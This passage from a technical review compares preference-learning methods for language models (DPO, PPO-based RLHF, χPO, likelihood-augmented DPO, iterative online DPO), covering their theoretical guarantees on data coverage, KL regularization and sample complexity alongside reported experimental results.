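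Taken literally, the condition for DPO is unrealistic for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, so C₁ is at least that large. The condition for PPO is weaker but not necessarily mild. At β = 0.1 and R = 2 the cap on the ratio is exp(40), or about 10¹⁷, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded divergence can still allow exponentially large ratios. Their comparison also assumes bounded rewards for PPO only. They argue that developers routinely clip or normalize a reward model's scores, while no equally natural limit exists for a class of policies.

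They also propose a remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which adds a KL penalty to DPO and estimates it on fresh, unlabeled responses from the current policy. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the Reddit summaries, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the divergence from 69 to 49. When they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback, a public set of about 60,000 prompts with model-rated responses, HyPO raised the length-corrected win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 chat benchmark from DPO's 28.4% to 30.7%. HyPO still scored below published PPO results on the summaries, so the missing penalty probably isn't DPO's only disadvantage.

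The worst-case analysis also leaves out generalization. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses described by 16 features, with comparisons among only 50 of them. Both DPO and reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response, even though it was not among the 50, while the average probability of the preferred responses in the data fell. The compared responses spanned all 16 features, so the comparisons gave indirect information about the other responses, as the pairs did for the unseen response in Zhu and colleagues' four-response example. In a second simulation, with 500 unrelated responses and comparisons among half of them, DPO still moved probability to the other half but had no information about which of those were good. A fall in the probability of preferred responses, which several groups had reported for DPO, can therefore be a sign of either successful extrapolation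 or failure.

### Which class contains the truth

Besides coverage, the two methods can be compared by what each has to learn. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards that are linear in one set of features and policies whose log-probabilities are, up to normalization, linear in another. Which method needs fewer comparisons depends on the sizes of the two sets, the amount of data and β. If the reward depends on 10 features and the policy on 1,000, fitting a reward model requires estimating far fewer numbers from the labelers' choices.

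The ranking of reward modelling and DPO can reverse when the true reward is outside the reward model's class. Reward modelling then has an error that more data can't remove, but DPO's shortfall still goes to zero as the sample grows if β is adjusted to the sample size.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) analyse such mismatches more generally in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning: A Dichotomy of RLHF and DPO*. Two of the cases follow from the definitions if data are unlimited and cover every response. If the reward class contains the true reward but the policy class is too small to contain π⋆, reward modelling finds the true reward and picks the policy in the class with the highest objective, so no other method can beat it. DPO picks the policy whose log-ratios best reproduce the labelers' choices, which may be a different one. If instead the policy class contains π⋆ but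 the reward class does not contain the true reward, DPO recovers π⋆, while reward modelling leads to optimizing the wrong reward. When both classes are wrong in the same way, neither method is always better, and DPO with newly collected comparisons can outperform both.

Shi and colleagues describe a finite-data case that favours reward modelling. When the true reward depends on only a few features, a reward model can exploit this sparsity and learn from significantly fewer samples than DPO needs. It is unclear which case a real system resembles. InstructGPT's reward model was about thirty times smaller than its largest policy, which makes an inadequate reward class plausible, but many later experiments start the reward model and the policy from the same fine-tuned model.

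### A changed link function

DPO may fail because the data are uninformative or because its loss makes poor use of them. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue for the second explanation in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* and blame the KL penalty. They measure how well the data cover a policy with a coefficient C, the average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over the policy's own responses. C is 1 for the reference policy. If a policy always gives a response that has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, C is a million, but the KL divergence is only 13.8 because it averages the logarithm of this ratio.

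They therefore add a penalty based on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which equals C up to a shift and a factor of two. A reward with a root-mean-square error of e on the reference policy's responses has an average error of at most about e√C on another policy's, as in the bound of Tang and colleagues. Subtracting a penalty of βC leaves an overestimate of at most

e√C − βC ≤ e² / (4β),

however far the policy moves. The penalty cancels the growth of the error because C grows faster than √C. A KL penalty can't do this, since it may grow only like the logarithm of C. The cost is that the penalty also lowers the estimate for good policies, by βC for the one that the learner hopes to match. Setting β near e/√C for that policy balances the two effects, and the total shortfall is then of order e√C.

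Like DPO, the method needs no separate reward model. For a broad family of penalties, the reward equals β times a fixed function of the ratio z = π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), called the link function, plus a term that cancels when two responses are compared. The link function is log z for the KL divergence and z + log z for the sum of the χ² and KL divergences. Huang and colleagues keep the KL part because a pure χ² penalty can set a probability to zero, where this formula fails. Their algorithm, χ²-preference optimization (χPO), is DPO with the link function z + log z and with the difference in implicit rewards clipped to a fixed range.

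The resulting guarantee requires about C · log N / ε² comparisons to come within ε of a given policy in true reward, where C is the value for that policy and N is the number of policies in the class. Depending only on that policy's C is called single-policy coverage. The number of comparisons plain DPO needs scales with the largest C in the class, even if the data cover the target policy well. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, bounded implicit rewards and a policy class that contains the best policy under the new penalty. The bound also has a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, as the bounds for reward models do, and the best β depends on the unknown C. The Bradley–Terry assumption is needed because, as Huang and colleagues prove, no method can achieve single-policy coverage under general preferences, which may be cyclic.

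They illustrate the difference with an example that has four responses and n comparisons. The reference policy gives a safe response with probability 1/2, two rare ones with probability 1/(2n) each, and a bad one otherwise. The safe response has a reward of 0.5. The learner knows that one rare response has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but not which is which. For large n, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, in which case the learner may guess wrong. For n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, a wrong guess leads DPO to give the worthless rare response 96% of the time, while χPO gives it 0.5% of the time and the safe response 99% of the time. A larger β helps DPO avoid this failure but keeps it closer to the reference policy, and in a more elaborate version of the example DPO fails at every β.

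Huang and colleagues also ran what they call preliminary experiments on the Reddit summaries, using a 1-billion-parameter model, three random seeds and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates in percent.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
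| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

The first row is a standard setting for DPO, and the difference there is within the noise. χPO's advantage is that it is less sensitive to bad settings. That fits the theory, but it is a weak reason to switch for a developer who can tune β and stop early. χPO also has a stronger total penalty than DPO at the same β, so rows with equal β do not compare the two methods at equal regularization.

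### The likelihood term

Another fix adds the negative log-probability of the preferred response to the DPO loss. This term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred responses. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu et al., 2024) derives it from pessimism.

Their learner picks the policy that does best against an adversary. The adversary chooses a reward function r to minimize

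η · ( average of r under π − average of r under a baseline policy − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) ) + L(r),

where L(r) is the usual loss on the comparisons and η sets how hard the adversary pushes. A reward function that contradicts the labelers makes L(r) large, so the adversary mostly lowers rewards where the data say little. This replaces the explicit confidence sets of Zhu and colleagues with a single weighted sum.

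If the order of the two choices can be swapped, the policy's best reply to a fixed r is the closed-form solution, with a value of β log Z. The adversary then minimizes η · ( β log Z − average of r under the baseline ) + L(r). Writing r as β log(π/π₀) + β log Z removes Z from both parts. L(r) becomes the DPO loss, and the rest becomes ηβ times the average of −log π(y|x) over the baseline's responses, plus a constant. Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the data as the baseline, which gives the likelihood term.

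In their small example of this effect, the reference policy gives responses a, b and c with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the only comparison prefers a to b. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever b has probability zero, so training may end with probability 0.5 on a and 0.5 on c, which is the worst response. The added term favours a and removes c.

The derivation guarantees that the shortfall relative to any policy the data cover shrinks like 1/√n with n comparisons, where coverage is defined as in Zhan and colleagues. Swapping the order requires a convexity condition on the reward functions, which linear models satisfy. Huang and colleagues call this condition unrealistic for language models and prove that without it the combined loss has no single-policy guarantee. The combined loss fails on their four-response example, where the data contain none of the responses that matter.

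Liu and colleagues retrained two Zephyr models of about 7 billion parameters and compared the results with plain DPO. MT-Bench has 160 questions, and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10.

| Starting model | Measure | DPO | DPO with likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Head-to-head win rate | 44.0% | 56.0% |
| Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected | 21.2% | 23.3% |
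| Gemma 7B | Head-to-head win rate | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| Gemma 7B | MT-Bench | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| Gemma 7B | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected | 15.4% | 15.5% |

All six differences have the same sign but are small. Each head-to-head rate comes from 150 prompts, so its standard error is about 4 points. The clearest effect was on the log-probability of preferred responses, which the term targets and which stayed notably higher than under DPO alone.

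Engineers were already using the likelihood term before the pessimism derivation appeared in May 2024. Xu and colleagues combined a preference loss with a likelihood loss for machine translation in January. Liu and colleagues point to similar components in papers by Pal and colleagues (February) and Hong and colleagues (March), and write that there was no theoretical understanding of why they helped. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (April), by Pang and colleagues at Meta, uses the term in repeated rounds of DPO on reasoning problems. In each round the model generates solutions, which are sorted into winners and losers by checking their final answers. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 55.6% for Llama 2 70B Chat to 73.1% after one round, 78.0% after two and 81.6% at the end. These gains come from the whole procedure. As evidence for the likelihood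 term itself, Pang and colleagues report that the log-probability of correct solutions fell during training without it.

Meta's report on Llama 3, which followed in July, describes adding the term to DPO with a weight of 0.2 to keep the format of responses stable and stop the log-probability of preferred responses from falling. Meta credits two empirical papers for this, one by Pang and colleagues and one by Pal and colleagues. The derivation came too late to have produced the idea, and Meta's stated reasons don't draw on it. Since the term had at least four empirical precedents, Meta would very probably have used it without the theory.

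The choice of weight supports the same conclusion. In Liu and colleagues' theorem, η and β both shrink like 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so the weight ηβ should be inversely proportional to n. Practitioners use a constant instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a configuration for TRL, an open-source training library, that weights the two losses equally. It attributes the method to *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* and explains that DPO alone may teach a model to tell good reasoning from bad without teaching it to produce good reasoning.

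## Collecting new comparisons as the model improves

A fixed set of comparisons covers responses from the models used to collect it. As training changes the policy, its responses move away from that set, and a better loss can only limit the resulting errors. Developers can also show labelers responses from the newer model and retrain on their choices. Some did this years before any theorem about language models supported it.

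### Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) names the 2020 work on summarization and Anthropic's first assistant as early cases of collecting new comparisons as the model improves. The usual reason for doing so is that the reward model is trained on an early policy's responses, which mostly deserve low rewards, so its scores become unreliable for the better responses of later policies.

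Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic collected comparisons, mostly with language models of 52 billion parameters:

- An initial model with no preference training supplied the responses for 44,000 comparisons of helpfulness and 42,000 of harmfulness.
- The researchers trained a reward model on these and used it to pick the best of several responses, most often 16. This added 52,000 comparisons of helpfulness and 2,000 of harmfulness.
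- For about five weeks they put a succession of RLHF-trained models in front of the crowdworkers, with new versions roughly every week, and collected 22,000 more comparisons of helpfulness.

The weekly rounds supplied only 14% of the comparisons, but Bai and colleagues report that crowdworkers rated the resulting models significantly higher. The new data also included more responses that the final reward model scored very highly. However, the group of crowdworkers changed during the project and probably got better at the task, which complicates these results. The researchers therefore ran another experiment with data set size and other settings held fixed, and they cite it as support for the same conclusion.

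They chose weekly rounds because of two measurements. First, the reward model was less accurate on pairs in which both responses scored highly, partly because such responses were rare in the data and because two good responses are hard to tell apart. Second, they split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against one of them. The two models gave the policy similar scores up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other one.

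These were research models, and Anthropic introduced its Claude assistant in 2023. Meta followed the same pattern for Llama 2, released in July 2023. Xiong and colleagues report that Meta began with about 1.5 million comparisons from public data sets, kept them in the mixture throughout, and collected about 1.4 million more, typically in weekly rounds. Those new comparisons were over 60 times as many as Anthropic collected in its weekly rounds.

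### A main policy and an enhancer

Xiong and colleagues modeled their December 2023 analysis on these two projects. They treat RLHF as a contextual bandit, a problem in which a learner sees a prompt, chooses responses and gets feedback on those responses only. In each of T rounds, the learner draws m prompts. For each prompt, it generates one response from a main policy and one from a second policy, called the enhancer. Labelers compare the two responses, and the learner refits the reward on all the comparisons so far.

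The main policy is the closed-form solution for the fitted reward, with no correction for uncertainty. If both responses came from the main policy and it never answered C, labelers would never see C. The enhancer supplies responses to make the comparison informative, and its own quality doesn't count in the guarantee.

To see how the algorithm chooses the enhancer, write π₁ for the main policy, θ̂ for the fitted reward weights and φ(π) for the average features of a policy's responses. Because π₁ is exactly optimal for the fitted reward,

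J(π⋆) − J(π₁) = ⟨θ⋆ − θ̂, φ(π⋆) − φ(π₁)⟩ − β · KL(π⋆ ‖ π₁).

With high probability the first term on the right is at most b · U(π⋆). Here b is the error bound for the fitted weights, and U(π) is the length of φ(π) − φ(π₁) in the norm of Σ⁻¹, the same measure of uncertainty that Zhu and colleagues subtract in their pessimistic method. The left side can't be negative, since π⋆ is the best policy. Therefore

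β · KL(π⋆ ‖ π₁) ≤ b · U(π⋆).

A policy that violates this inequality can't be the best. The algorithm chooses the enhancer from the policies that satisfy it by taking the one with the largest U. If labelers have compared A with B many times but never seen C, this choice moves probability toward C, within the limit set by the KL term.

The proof starts from π⋆ being one of the candidates, which means the enhancer's U is at least U(π⋆), so the main policy's shortfall is at most b times the enhancer's U. Comparing the two policies' responses then reduces the uncertainty in the direction where it was largest. With d features there are d independent directions, so U can stay large for only about d log d rounds. U must therefore be small in some round, and that round's main policy is close to optimal.

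Xiong and colleagues prove that with d/(γ²ε²) comparisons per round, one of these main policies comes within ε of the best. The learner finds out which one by testing them all on a validation set. The total is about d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons, up to logarithms. The offline bound of Zhu and colleagues needs about d/(γ²ε²) times the square of a coverage term, so the extra factor of d is roughly the price of not needing coverage. (Later analyses of the penalized objective obtain much faster rates.)

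For d = 10, ε = 0.1 and rewards that differ by at most 1, the formula gives 36 rounds of 26,000 comparisons, ignoring constants. For d = 1,000 it gives about 9,100 rounds, or 175 years at one round a week. The theorem is an upper bound, so it doesn't imply that Anthropic's five weeks were too short, but it also can't explain why five rounds helped.

A second version of the algorithm uses the reference policy as the enhancer and needs existing data that cover the difference between the best policy and the reference policy. When old and new comparisons are about equally numerous, as they were for Llama 2, the part of the bound that depends on coverage shrinks roughly like one over the square root of their number. But a developer with such data could also apply a pessimistic method without collecting new comparisons. Xiong and colleagues expect new comparisons to improve coverage, because the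 main policy approaches the best policy and its responses enter the data. Their explicit bound does not account for this effect, so in this version the advantage of new data is a conjecture that they test by experiment.

The theorems assume linear rewards, a single Bradley–Terry model that describes the labelers throughout, and prompts that always come from the same distribution. Anthropic's project departed from the last two assumptions because its crowdworkers changed and each response they chose became part of the conversation, so later prompts depended on the model.

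### What the experiments ran

For a neural network, U has no closed form, so Xiong and colleagues simplify the idea to making the two policies differ while keeping the KL divergence between them moderate. They list three substitutes for the enhancer. The first two were already in use, as Anthropic had compared models saved at different points in training and Meta had also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are. The third is best-of-n sampling from the main policy, which keeps the KL divergence below log n − (n−1)/n, or about 1.2 for n = 8.

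None of these stand-ins measures uncertainty. Best-of-n sampling picks the responses that the reward model rates highest, which may not be the ones whose ratings are most uncertain. The proof for the case without good initial data depends on the uncertainty-maximizing choice, so the step that distinguishes the algorithm from ordinary iteration is missing in practice. Companies also used two of the stand-ins before the theorem existed. Bai and colleagues say they showed crowdworkers several models at once to monitor progress and perhaps to diversify the data.

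The smaller of Xiong and colleagues' two experiments is closer to the theory because it uses the second version of the algorithm, with the reference policy as enhancer. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on helpfulness prompts from Anthropic's data, and a 13-billion-parameter reward model replaced human labelers. Every method was limited to about 77,000 of its labels. Plain DPO received them all at the start, while the iterative method received 25,000 at the start and 52,000 over three rounds of DPO.

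Two other methods used the judge's labels only to train their own reward models, then generated new responses, labeled them with those models and ran DPO on the result. One samples from the reference policy and accepts each response with a probability that depends on its fitted reward, so the accepted responses approximate the optimal policy. At β = 0.1, with a gap of 1 between typical and best rewards, it accepts only about one response in 22,000. The other, which Xiong and colleagues introduced, lowers β in stages and samples from the previous stage each time. With eleven stages, each one accepts about 40% of responses.

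| Method | New labels from the judge | Judge's average reward | GPT-4 score against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | none | 0.27 | – |
| DPO | none | 2.15 | 0.50 |
| Rejection sampling | none | 2.25 | 0.53 |
| Rejection sampling in stages | none | 2.59 | 0.57 |
| Three rounds of DPO | 52,000 | 2.67 | 0.65 |

Iteration with new labels improved the most over DPO, but sampling in stages achieved 85% of that gain without new labels. The GPT-4 scores in the last two rows come from 100 prompts each and have standard errors of 0.03 to 0.04, so the difference between them could be noise. Part of the improvement from round to round may come from longer responses, whose average length grew from 161 to 263 tokens (plain DPO's averaged 241).

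The larger experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model whose only fine-tuning was supervised. It used best-of-8 sampling for exploration and again took preferences from the 13-billion-parameter reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges responses to 805 prompts against those of its own November 2023 version, the win rate after three rounds was 30.5%, or 24.2% when corrected for length. This was well above the result for the same model trained with offline DPO. In their introduction, Xiong and colleagues cite a higher win rate, 34.79%, and say that the model beats many larger language models. To reach that figure, they also switched to a stronger reward model, filtered the prompts heavily and added prompts written by GPT-4. The result was impressive for a model of this size in early 2024, but it reflects the combined effect of all these changes.

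Other groups reached similar results without the theory. Tran and colleagues ran repeated rounds of DPO with a preference model of only 0.4 billion parameters and got a length-corrected win rate of 26.4% on the same benchmark. They used the latest policy as the new reference in each round, while Xiong and colleagues always return to the original one. Updating the reference weakens the KL penalty, because each round multiplies the policy by another factor of exp(r/β). After three rounds with an unchanged reward, the optimal policy is the same as for a single run with a third of the KL coefficient. In the three-response example at β = 1, the probability of C would be 86% instead of 34%. Yuan and colleagues, whose language model judged its own responses, also began using repeated DPO at about the same time, so the loop would very likely have spread without the bandit analysis.

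### A recipe for open-source developers

By early 2024 iteration was standard at the companies that had described their methods, while most open-source projects still used DPO on fixed data. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tried to change this by publishing a recipe that others could reproduce, along with the models, data and code. Several of them had worked on the bandit analysis.

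They argue that a fixed data set can't be enough because training changes a model's responses so much. In Anthropic's runs, the KL divergence from the initial model could exceed 25. At that value, a response from the trained model is typically e²⁵, or about 70 billion, times as likely under the trained model as under the initial one. Comparisons of the initial model's responses would hardly ever include a similar response.

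Since open-source developers usually can't afford human labelers, the recipe replaces them with a preference model trained on public comparisons. Dong and colleagues built two kinds from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. One gives each response a score, as Bradley–Terry requires. The other takes both responses as input and predicts which is better. Because such pairwise models can be biased toward the first response, Dong and colleagues randomized the order during training. On a benchmark of reward models, the pairwise model was more accurate on reasoning (94.7% against 86.4%), and the two were within two points of each other on chat and safety.

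Dong and colleagues credit the bandit analysis with formulating the loop and explaining why it helps. As evidence that the loop works, they cite Anthropic's and Meta's results and a dozen papers, including the bandit analysis, in which iterative versions of direct preference methods beat the offline ones. In this case theory contributed to a practical tool, since people who had proved theorems about the loop wrote the instructions for running it. They mainly passed on the loop itself, which they also credit to Anthropic and Meta.

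### New responses without new judgments

If a fixed preference model replaces people, further rounds produce new responses but no new human judgments. In the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) call training on-policy if the responses come from the current model, whereas "offline" and "online" usually distinguish a fixed data set from continuing interaction. PPO with a fixed reward model is on-policy even though no one labels anything during training, and many papers, including the ones below, also call it online. Anthropic's weekly rounds provided both new responses and new human judgments.

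It isn't obvious why new responses alone should help. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested this on four public data sets covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabeled all the pairs, standing in for human judgment. The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these pairs. The online runs used the same pairs to train a preference model of the same size, which then labeled fresh responses from the policy as it trained. Both used the same loss, a variant of DPO's with a squared error.

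Online and offline training both eventually over-optimized. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online runs generally had the higher win rate, and their best result was higher on all four data sets. The difference was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two. The setup favoured the offline runs, because the researchers tried several learning rates, regularization strengths and training lengths for them but used a single setting for the online runs.

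Tang and colleagues then tested possible explanations:

- **Variety of responses.** They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the order and trained an offline policy on them. With the original order this would have reproduced the online run exactly. With the shuffled order there was little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on the chat data, where it nearly closed the gap. Light shuffling did no harm.
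- **Quality of responses.** They generated pairs with the final online policies, which had very high win rates, and had the large preference model label them. A policy trained on these pairs improved only slightly on its starting point.
- **Accuracy of judgments.** The separate preference model predicted the large model's choices better than a policy of the same size did. But among offline policies, those that were better at telling good responses from bad were not noticeably better at writing them. The online policies picked the preferred response in the original pairs less than half the time and still wrote better ones.

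The offline-trained policy was far worse than the policy that produced its data. This contradicts a common reading of the closed form, in which offline training improves on whichever policy produced the data. Tang and colleagues suspect that the derivation fails because it assumes the data cover every possible response. A fixed set of excellent responses contains little information about the mediocre ones the starting model gives. They found that offline training improved when the data came from a policy close to the starting model, much as in the first stage of an online run.

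The shuffling result is weaker evidence against coverage as Song and colleagues define it. Their condition for DPO concerns every response that any policy in the class might give, so no finite data set meets it, including the shuffled one. The experiment still shows that matching the content of an online run's data isn't enough to match that run's results.

Tang and colleagues report that the gap persists with a different type of loss and with larger policies, but they didn't test state-of-the-art models. They also found that the separate preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from that model's training pairs. This supports the original reason for collecting new human labels, since new responses alone can't correct the decline in accuracy.

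### When judging is easier than writing

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) begins with a theorem that makes the gap look more puzzling. If the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions, and training always finds the exact optimum, then DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same set of solutions, whatever the data cover. (With a reference policy, the policy class must also contain the unrestricted optimum.) Both methods fit the function that makes the labelers' choices most probable, and writing that function as a reward or as a policy doesn't change the result. Labels from a reward model trained on the same comparisons can't add information about people's preferences.

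The accompanying experiments use summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The reward model starts from the same fine-tuned model as the policy and learns from the same comparisons. For online DPO, the policy generates 25 summaries of each post, and the ones the reward model scores highest and lowest form a new pair. The table gives percentage win rates against human-written summaries, averaged over three runs.

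| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO from the DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online DPO did better by about 6 points with the same loss and number of training steps. The proposed explanation is that, for many tasks, judging a response is easier than writing one. A few checks might be enough to recognize a good summary, and a network can learn a simple rule like that from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that scores highest under this rule. This limits the search to policies that are optimal for simple reward functions, while DPO searches all policies and needs more data to find a good one.

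Xiong and colleagues had already noted that the number of comparisons in their bounds depends on the reward model's complexity, not the policy's, and Shi and colleagues had a similar result about sparse rewards. Those arguments rely on a smaller class of reward functions or on a method that exploits sparsity. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* instead relies on the tendency of large networks to learn simple functions first, so its explanation can apply even if the reward model is as large as the policy.

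Some of the evidence is indirect. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters did nearly as well as one with 6.9 billion at picking the best of several summaries generated by a 6.9-billion-parameter policy. Reward models also predicted held-out choices better than DPO-trained policies of the same size.

More direct evidence comes from two tasks designed to remove the difference in difficulty. In one, the models wrote two-word summaries, and online DPO improved the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the other, the true reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a hidden human-written one. Judging a summary this way requires knowing the hidden text, and anyone who knew that text could copy it. Online DPO scored 0.352 and offline DPO scored 0.354.

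The explanation predicted both results, but other explanations also fit them. Shortening the summaries also makes coverage much easier, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows only 2.5 billion two-token texts. In the ROUGE-L task, the reward model may have learned too little about the hidden texts for the policy to learn anything from it.

The paper's argument that coverage isn't the whole explanation is also open to dispute. It argues that adding a KL penalty to DPO, as Song and colleagues did, doesn't close the gap completely, and that its own online and offline runs use the same regularizer. But a DPO loss constrains the policy only on the responses in its data, so the same formula regularizes differently when those responses come from the model being trained.

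In a further experiment, the 1.4-billion-parameter fine-tuned model generated all the pairs and GPT-4o labeled them. Offline DPO then reached a win rate of 56.8%, close to the 58.8% of online DPO from the same starting point. GPT-4o was both labeler and judge, which may account for part of the rise from 49.7%. Even so, the result agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that offline training works better on responses close to the starting model's own. A further round of online DPO from the DPO model raised the win rate to 65.2% without new labels from GPT-4o.

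Tang and colleagues' shuffled data are harder to reconcile with the idea that judging is easier than writing. A separate preference model had already labeled the pairs in that experiment, so the offline policy had access to whatever simple rule that model had learned. On three of the four data sets, the offline policy still gained little from it. The order in which the policy saw its own responses must have mattered too, which the difference in difficulty between judging and writing doesn't explain.

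## The KL penalty, faster rates and greedy sampling

Under the bound of Xiong and colleagues, getting twice as close to the best policy takes four times as many comparisons, just as it would without a KL penalty. Later analyses of the same objective show that the penalty reduces this to twice as many once the fitted reward is fairly accurate. The penalty also keeps the policy from settling on a single response, so a learner may not need to explore deliberately.

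### Why small reward errors cost little

Let π̂ be the best policy for a fitted reward, and write Δ for the true reward minus the fitted one. The shortfall of π̂ is

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = (average of Δ under π⋆) − (average of Δ under π̂) − β · KL(π⋆ ‖ π̂).

Xiong and colleagues used this identity for linear rewards but dropped the last term when they bounded the shortfall. Keeping it gives a better bound. Suppose the fitted reward is off by at most e on any response. Pinsker's inequality, a standard limit on how much two distributions with a given divergence can differ, implies that the two averages differ by at most e·√(2·KL). Therefore

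shortfall ≤ e·√(2·KL) − β·KL ≤ e² / (2β),

whatever the value of KL. Halving the error cuts this bound to a quarter.

The three-response example behaves this way. At β = 1, suppose the fitted reward is right about A and B but too high for C:

| C overrated by | Actual shortfall | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.0192 | 0.0200 |
| 0.2 | 0.0047 | 0.0050 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.0013 |

(An error of 0.2 on C alone counts as e = 0.1, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the policy.)

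A policy that always gives the response with the highest fitted reward can lose more. If two responses differ by 0.1 in true reward and the fit reverses their order, the policy gives the worse one every time and loses the full 0.1. Its worst-case shortfall is proportional to the error rather than to its square. With the penalty, two responses of nearly equal reward keep nearly the same odds as under the reference policy, so reversing their order does little harm.

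A fitted reward's error typically shrinks like 1/√n with n comparisons, so its square shrinks like 1/n. The number of comparisons sufficient to get within ε then grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε². For a learner that keeps collecting data, the shortfall in round t falls like 1/t instead of 1/√t. Over T rounds, shortfalls of 1/t add up to about log T, while shortfalls of 1/√t add up to about 2√T. After a million rounds, the totals are about 14 and 2,000, ignoring constants.

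This sketch leaves out a difficulty. Comparisons limit the average error on the responses in the data, not the largest error on any response, so a proof still has to deal with coverage. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024), by Heyang Zhao and colleagues, does this with a two-stage sampling method that needs about

max( D²/β², 1/(βε) ) · log N

samples. Here N is the number of candidate reward functions and D measures how well the reference policy covers other responses. The first term doesn't depend on ε, so it is a fixed cost that becomes unimportant as ε shrinks. The paper also proves that, for small ε, every method that learns from numerical ratings needs at least on the order of log N/(βε) of them.

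*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) credits Tiapkin and colleagues with an earlier 1/ε rate, published in 2023 for a different reinforcement-learning setting. It also notes that the coverage term can be arbitrarily large. Two papers from 2025 avoided that problem with familiar tools. One obtained logarithmic regret by adding an optimistic bonus to the fitted reward. The other used pessimism to get the 1/ε rate from fixed data that cover only the best policy.

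### Sampling without a bonus

Wu, Yang and colleagues proved in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (October 2025) that a learner can achieve the fast rate without optimism or pessimism. In each round of their online algorithm, the current policy and the reference policy each respond to a random prompt. A labeler compares the two responses, and the learner refits the reward to all the comparisons so far by maximum likelihood. The next policy is the closed-form solution for the fitted reward. The offline version fits the reward once to existing comparisons and returns the resulting policy.

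One version of Xiong and colleagues' algorithm draws its responses in the same way but needs existing data with good coverage. Wu and colleagues can do without such data because of how little the penalty lets a policy change. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1. Then exp(r/β) and its average Z both lie between 1 and exp(1/β), so every policy the learner might adopt satisfies

exp(−1/β) ≤ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ≤ exp(1/β).

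The upper limit is the cap that Song and colleagues used in their analysis of PPO. The lower limit helps exploration. If the reference policy gives a response 10% of the time and β = 1, the learner's policy gives it at least 3.7% of the time, however low its estimated reward. Without a penalty, a greedy learner might never return to a good response after an unlucky start.

The offline proof begins with a version of the quadratic bound: the shortfall is at most 1/β times the average squared reward error under some policy between the fitted one and the best one. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so Wu and colleagues measure each error relative to the average error on the reference policy's responses. The ratio limit then lets them replace the unknown in-between policy with the reference policy, at the price of a factor exp(2/β). Another factor, C, accounts for any mismatch between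 the reference policy and the data, and equals 1 if the reference policy generated both responses in every pair. Finally, with m comparisons, the maximum likelihood fit has a mean squared error of at most 6·exp(1)·log(N/δ)/m on the differences in the data. Multiplying these factors gives their Theorem 4. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy is within ε of the best if

m ≥ (6/β) · exp(2/β + 1) · C · log(N/δ) / ε.

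Theorem 2 covers the online algorithm under the same assumptions, which are Bradley–Terry preferences and realizability. The proof gives a regret of at most

(4/β) · exp(2/β + 1) · d · log(NT/δ),

although the theorem's statement abbreviates the first factors to exp(1/β). The quantity d is the eluder dimension, which measures how often a new comparison can be surprising given all the earlier ones. For rewards that are linear in a set of features, it is roughly the number of features times a logarithm of T. Wu and colleagues prove similar theorems for preferences that don't come from a reward and may be cyclic, but with worse constants. At β = 1, the offline requirement is about 800 times as large.

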